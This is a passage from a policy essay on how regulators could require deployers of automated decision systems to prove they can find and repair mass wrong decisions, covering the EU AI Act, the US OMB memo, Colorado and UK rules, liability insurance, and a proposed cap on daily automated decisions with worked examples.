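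A regulator could base the size of the bond on past failures at other deployers instead of the company's own forecast. It could then reduce the bond for a company that quickly found faults planted as a test. Halving the assumed detection delay would halve the bond, which would reward care much as the petrol station insurers did.

Private insurance might be less effective for AI at first. An insurer can find out a fuel tank's age and material, and it has records of thousands of leaks. It has much less information about a new model. A shared pool like the nuclear industry's would also be risky for AI. That pool works because the owners of other plants can still contribute after an accident at one. If twenty lenders used the same vendor's faulty model, they could all owe compensation at once, leaving no one to contribute.

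AI systems also change much faster than reactors. A deployer that updated its model every month would run 24 versions in two years, and an exercise held every two years, as for nuclear plants, would test only one of them. Britain's banking rule, which requires new tests after a material change, suits AI better. The definition of "material" would have to cover settings and data feeds as well as the model. To keep the cost down, software could replay old cases after every change, with a full exercise once a year and whenever the deployer adopted a new model or source of data.

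When a regulator suspends a mine, the company loses money, but when it suspends a benefits model, claimants may lose their payments. A regulator that knows this will hesitate, and the deployer will expect it to. The exercise should therefore include a week in which staff decide cases without the model, so that switching it off is a realistic threat. When the deployer is a ministry, someone outside the government's control, such as an independent auditor, may also have to publish the result, because a regulator that answers to the same ministers may be slow to order a suspension.

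## What AI law requires now, and what a stricter rule would cost

The main rules on AI decisions in the European Union, the United States and Britain require some preparation for errors, mostly risk assessments and appeals. None requires a deployer to show that it could find and repair thousands of wrong decisions.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act imposes its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems, including those that decide on public benefits, score borrowers, price life and health insurance or screen job applicants. Three of the Act's articles cover what happens when such a system goes wrong.

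Article 20 sets out providers' duty to take corrective action, which Article 16 refers to in *Obligations of providers and deployers*, Eduverse's copy of the amended text. A provider with reason to think its system breaks the Act must immediately bring it into line, withdraw it, disable it or recall it. These steps change or remove the software, so a provider could take them without anyone correcting any past decision.

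The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties, including monitoring the system. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the regulator and suspend use. A benefit agency whose model was wrongly cutting people off would probably have to stop using it. The article doesn't require the agency to have staff who could take over, or to reopen the decisions the model had already made.

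Deployers must also keep the system's logs for a period that suits its purpose, with a minimum of six months unless another law provides otherwise. Errors can take much longer than that to detect. Michigan's unemployment agency made automatic fraud findings for 22 months. If it had deleted each log after six months, it would have lost almost three-quarters of the logs by the time it stopped.

Article 27 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring proof in advance. Some deployers must assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it: public bodies, private providers of public services, lenders that score borrowers, and insurers that price life or health cover. The European Commission's *Article 27* requires them to describe what they will do if the risks materialise, including their arrangements for governance and complaints. They must then send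 the regulator a completed questionnaire, but they don't have to wait for approval or test the measures they describe. An agency could promise a repair team and launch its model before setting one up. Most private employers don't have to do the assessment.

None of these three articles applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed above, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys and medical devices. Systems already in use on the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A lender could therefore install a model in November 2027 and remain exempt from the high-risk rules for years, which gives it some reason to put off major improvements.

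### American and British rules

US federal agencies follow memo M-25-21, which the White House budget office (OMB) issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects, such as who gets a benefit or a federal job. Before using such a system, an agency must test it, plan how to reduce its risks and write an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and an official must sign it to accept the risk. After launch, the agency must monitor the system and, where appropriate, offer people a timely human review and a chance to appeal. An agency that doesn't follow these practices must stop using the AI.

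Like its predecessor under President Biden, this memo sets conditions that must be met before launch. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces both memos to the same decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics.

The memo also exempts small, short pilots if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, which leaves room for staged release. The officer can waive a requirement that would seriously impede critical operations, but the agency must normally publish a summary of the reasons.

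The memo wouldn't cover many of the mass errors described in earlier sections, because its definition of AI excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. Veterans Affairs' software for survivor claims applies fixed rules, and so did Robodebt. The memo also binds only federal agencies, not state Medicaid offices or private insurers.

Even an agency covered by the memo may be unable to tell which records its AI tools helped create. Veterans Affairs gave its clinical staff AI chat tools but could not identify those records, so it could not search them later for safety problems, according to FedScoop's *VA clinical staff rushed to use generative AI without oversight, watchdog finds*. The inspector general conducted the review between October 2025 and February 2026, before the memo's one-year deadline for the required practices. The department accepted the recommendations, including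 one to evaluate the tools as high-impact.

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that the new law drops the duties to manage risks and assess impacts. From 1 January 2027, deployers must tell people when an automated system will materially influence an important decision about them, and explain an unfavourable result within 30 days. People can ask the deployer to correct inaccurate data and have a human reconsider the decision. The reviewer must have the authority to overturn it and can't simply defer to the system. The firm warned in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could still delay the law.

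Colorado's right to human review is weak against mass errors because a deployer owes it only "to the extent commercially reasonable". If 3,000 people ask for a review in the same month, the deployer can argue that reviewing them all would be unreasonable, even though its own fault caused the requests. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and must usually give the deployer 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed. EPIC, a privacy group, objects that people can't sue and that many of the industries likely to use these systems are exempt.

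In Britain, people have a right to know about significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement, to contest them and to have a person intervene. A deployer that makes such decisions systematically must first assess the risks to people's data rights. Under draft guidance from the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), deployers should also have ways to diagnose errors and a process for documenting how they will resolve them. The corrective action the ICO suggests includes changing a threshold, retraining the model or adding human oversight, all of which improve future decisions.

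### Who would pay

The EU has also rewritten its law on defective products. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Victims don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. If a system's complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume the defect once the victim shows that it is likely. That would have helped the Idaho claimants who spent tens of thousands of dollars on experts.

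*Directive 2024/2853* wouldn't help Ruth recover her late fee. It covers only death or injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that nobody uses professionally. Its preamble states that purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not trigger liability on their own. If four weeks without medicine had given Ruth a heart attack, she might have a claim against the software's manufacturer. To recover only the fee, she would have to rely on national law or data protection law. Britain has not changed its product liability rules, though the Law Commission is consulting on reform, according to Cleary Gottlieb.

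A deployer could insure itself against the claims that remain, but insurers are cutting back this cover, especially in the United States. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording, introduced an optional exclusion for general liability policies. It removes cover for losses "arising out of generative artificial intelligence" (Jones Day, 2026). Rosanes (2026) reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that by August, 2,369 records of such exclusions were in force and no insurer offered a standard state-regulated product to replace the cover.

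General liability insurance mainly pays for injury and damage to property, so this exclusion would make little difference to someone who lost only money. That kind of loss usually falls under errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers professional mistakes. Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that exclusions are spreading there too. According to Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, the insurer Berkley has introduced an "absolute" exclusion for these policies, which removes cover for any claim involving the use, development or deployment of AI.

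Whether Verisk's new liability exclusions apply to an AI system will depend largely on how they define generative AI. Verisk defines it as a model, trained on data, that can create "content or responses", according to Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. A language model that writes refusal letters clearly fits. A credit model that produces only a score may not, although a lawyer could argue that a score is a response. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over the exclusions.

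Insurers have not stopped covering AI losses entirely. Jones Day argues that some cyber and technology policies may still pay for them. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that certain British insurers are explicitly writing AI cover into their policies. In America, a lawyer quoted by Carrier Management (2026) thinks some insurers may charge extra for the risk instead of excluding it. But Fenwick, a law firm, warns that insurers are narrowing each type of policy separately, so a company may have no policy that covers a particular loss. If a regulator made insurance compulsory now, some deployers might be unable to buy it.

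### Plans and appeals, but no demonstration

These rules would make a deployer document a good deal. Article 27, the federal memo and the British guidance all call for some account of how the deployer would deal with problems. The federal memo also requires testing the AI before launch, but not testing the people who would correct its mistakes. Appeals under American and British law depend on each victim noticing the error and complaining, and few do.

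An agency could therefore comply with all of them and still be unable to list the people its model had wronged. Landau and colleagues propose a stress test, repeated after any non-trivial change to a system, that goes further because someone has to try out the process for contesting decisions. For workers at least, the AI Act lets European countries adopt more protective rules on employers' use of AI, as the marked-up text from Osborne Clarke (2026) shows.

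### A cap on daily decisions

A stricter rule could make the exposure formula's limit legally binding, so that the number of decisions a deployer may automate depends on how many it could repair. The example rule below uses invented numbers.

The regulator chooses a planning fault, which is the fault a deployer must be ready for. It hits a share *p* of decisions and goes unnoticed for *T* days. The regulator also sets *W*, the longest acceptable time in days for finishing the repairs once the deployer has found the fault. For a deployer that can repair *C* files a day, the cap on daily decisions, *D*, is then

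*D ≤ (C × W) / (p × T)*.

Suppose the invented agency has ten people who can each repair 20 files a day, so *C* is 200. The regulator allows 30 days for repairs and tells the agency to plan for a fault that affects 3 percent of decisions for 60 days. The agency could repair 6,000 files in that time, and each daily decision it automated would add 1.8 expected victims (3 percent of 60). It could therefore automate about 3,333 decisions a day (6,000 / 1.8), compared with the 10,000 it makes now.

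The agency can raise this limit in several ways.

| What changes | Daily limit |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,333 |
| The agency finds the fault in 20 days | 10,000 |
| Batch correction repairs two-thirds of the cases | 10,000 |
| Staff repair 400 files a day | 6,667 |
| The planning fault hits 6 percent of decisions | 1,667 |
| The agency takes 22 months to find the fault, as in Michigan | about 300 |

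Cutting the detection delay from 60 days to 20 would raise the cap as much as tripling the repair staff, but it would be better for the public. Either change would let the agency automate all 10,000 decisions, but with only the extra staff it would still wrong 18,000 people before anyone noticed the fault, compared with 6,000 with faster detection.

The 30 days start only when the agency finds the fault, and by then somebody wronged on the first day has already waited 60 days. If staff repaired the oldest cases first, that person would get their money almost immediately, and nobody would wait much more than 60 days in total. If staff took files at random, some people could wait 90 days.

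The cap is only as reliable as the estimates used to calculate it. At the pace of the Dutch childcare assessments, that programme's first 420 staff could have supported a cap of only about 190 decisions a day. The regulator would need to measure *C* and *T* in an exercise with real staff, and base *p* on past faults elsewhere. A real fault could still be worse than the planned one. If it affected 10 percent of decisions, an agency at its limit of 3,333 decisions a day would have 20,000 victims and need 100 days to repair their cases.

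### What the cap would cost

The most obvious drawback of a stricter rule is delay. Veterans Affairs says the average time to complete a claim has fallen by 42 percent since January 2025, to 81 days, according to GovCIO's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims*, which implies an earlier average of about 140 days. The department credits part of the improvement to automation and part to better use of its resources.

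The US Department of Veterans Affairs completed 1,418,000 disability claims between 1 October 2025 and 22 March 2026, or about 8,200 a day. Suppose a cap, meant to guard against a fault that might never happen, had let automation help with only 3,333 claims a day. Nearly 60 percent of veterans would have gone without it. If automation had produced the entire 59-day improvement in the average wait, the cap would have lengthened that wait by about 35 days, to 116. If automation had produced a quarter of the improvement, the cap would have added about nine days.

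However, much of this software fetches medical records and flags files that are ready for the next step. A department official told Congress that staff make the decisions and that the automation will not deny a claim. A cap that counted every file the software had touched would slow useful clerical work. Colorado's test is a better boundary because it covers output that affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor in it, and excludes clerical uses. A tool that summarises medical evidence would still be a hard case, because leaving out one document could change the result.

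The cap could also lead to more wrong decisions. Suppose, as before, that the agency's staff get 1 percent of decisions wrong and its model gets 0.5 percent wrong. Moving 6,667 decisions a day back to staff would add about 33 errors a day, or 12,200 a year. If the planning fault happened, the cap would reduce the number of people wronged by 12,000. On a simple count, the cap would therefore reduce errors only if such a fault happened at least about once a year. Many of the extra errors would also be scattered, so the agency might never find them.

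But the agency would do better to hire 20 more repairers, which would raise its cap to 10,000 decisions a day, than the roughly 333 caseworkers it would need to decide 6,667 files a day by hand. If each repairer cost $80,000 a year, the 20 would cost $1.6 million, or about 44 cents per decision.

The repairers could also review decisions between emergencies. Even the original ten could check 200 randomly chosen decisions a day, and the planning fault would affect about six of those. If they recognised the errors and saw what they had in common, the agency would probably find the fault well within 20 days, which would raise its limit to 10,000 without extra staff. The review work would have to be easy to drop when a repair began. Caseworkers with their own queue of claims would be less useful, because moving them to repairs would make other people wait.

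For small deployers, the fixed costs matter more than the cap. At the firm that screens 200 job applicants a month, the planning fault would affect 12 people in 60 days, and one employee could reopen their files in an afternoon. But if an independent exercise cost $50,000 a year, it would add about $21 to the cost of each of the firm's decisions, compared with less than two cents for each of the agency's.

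Lawmakers have already backed away from lighter requirements than this. Colorado's governor complained of a "complex compliance regime" when he signed the state's first law, and Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) links the rewrite to wider worries about overregulation. The EU said it delayed its own rules partly because compliance was more burdensome than expected while technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It also softened a duty to train staff in AI, partly because of the burden on smaller companies. Adding a new exercise to the existing paperwork would probably meet the same resistance. A regulator might face less of it by letting deployers that pass the exercise skip some of the paperwork.

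### Making the rule fairer

The regulator could exempt any deployer whose planning fault would affect fewer than, say, 100 people. With the numbers above, that means anyone making up to about 55 decisions a day. But many small deployers may use the same model. The hiring vendor that Bommasani and colleagues studied served 156 employers. If each screened 200 applicants a month, one fault in a shared model could affect about 1,870 people, though each employer would see only 12 of them. So the vendor would have to take the test on behalf of its customers.

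Small deployers could also share a repair team. Suppose twenty lenders each decide 500 applications a day, and each would need to repair 30 files a day if it had a fault. One shared team of that size would be enough if only one lender had a fault. If a fault in a common model hit all twenty, the team would need 600 days to repair 18,000 files. Lenders that share a team should therefore not all depend on the same model, unless the team is large enough for all of them.

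A shared fund has the same weakness, but it could pay victims whose deployer had gone bankrupt. The EU's product liability directive already allows countries to set up compensation schemes for that situation, preferably without public money. These schemes would cover only the kinds of harm in the directive, so a fund for wrong decisions would need a separate law. The people running the fund also couldn't find the victims if the deployer had kept poor records.

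Decisions that are harder to undo need tighter limits. For small sums that people can wait for, the regulator might allow 90 days for repairs, which would let the agency automate 10,000 decisions a day with its original ten staff. If a mistake could get somebody evicted, the regulator might allow seven days, and the limit would fall to about 780 decisions a day. A repair deadline works only if the harm can be repaired. Nobody can return a job that has gone to somebody else, so for hiring the regulator would have to limit the number of victims directly. If it accepted at most 20 victims from one planning fault, an employer could automate 11 decisions a day. A large employer would find that close to a ban, and might reasonably ask whether its recruiters would make fewer mistakes.

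Every deployer faces the same question, and a test that applied only to AI would reward organisations for keeping human decision-making whose errors nobody measures. The Dutch disability agency, which is still repairing wage errors made by its staff, would have failed such a test badly.

A regulator can't cap a benefit office whose staff make the decisions in the same way, because people would have nowhere else to apply. It could still make the office take the test and publish the result. It could also require an agency that wants to automate to first have independent experts recheck a random sample of its staff's decisions. The federal memo already requires an impact assessment to compare the expected benefits of AI with existing agency processes, but the assessment doesn't have to measure how many errors the staff make or how many the agency repairs.
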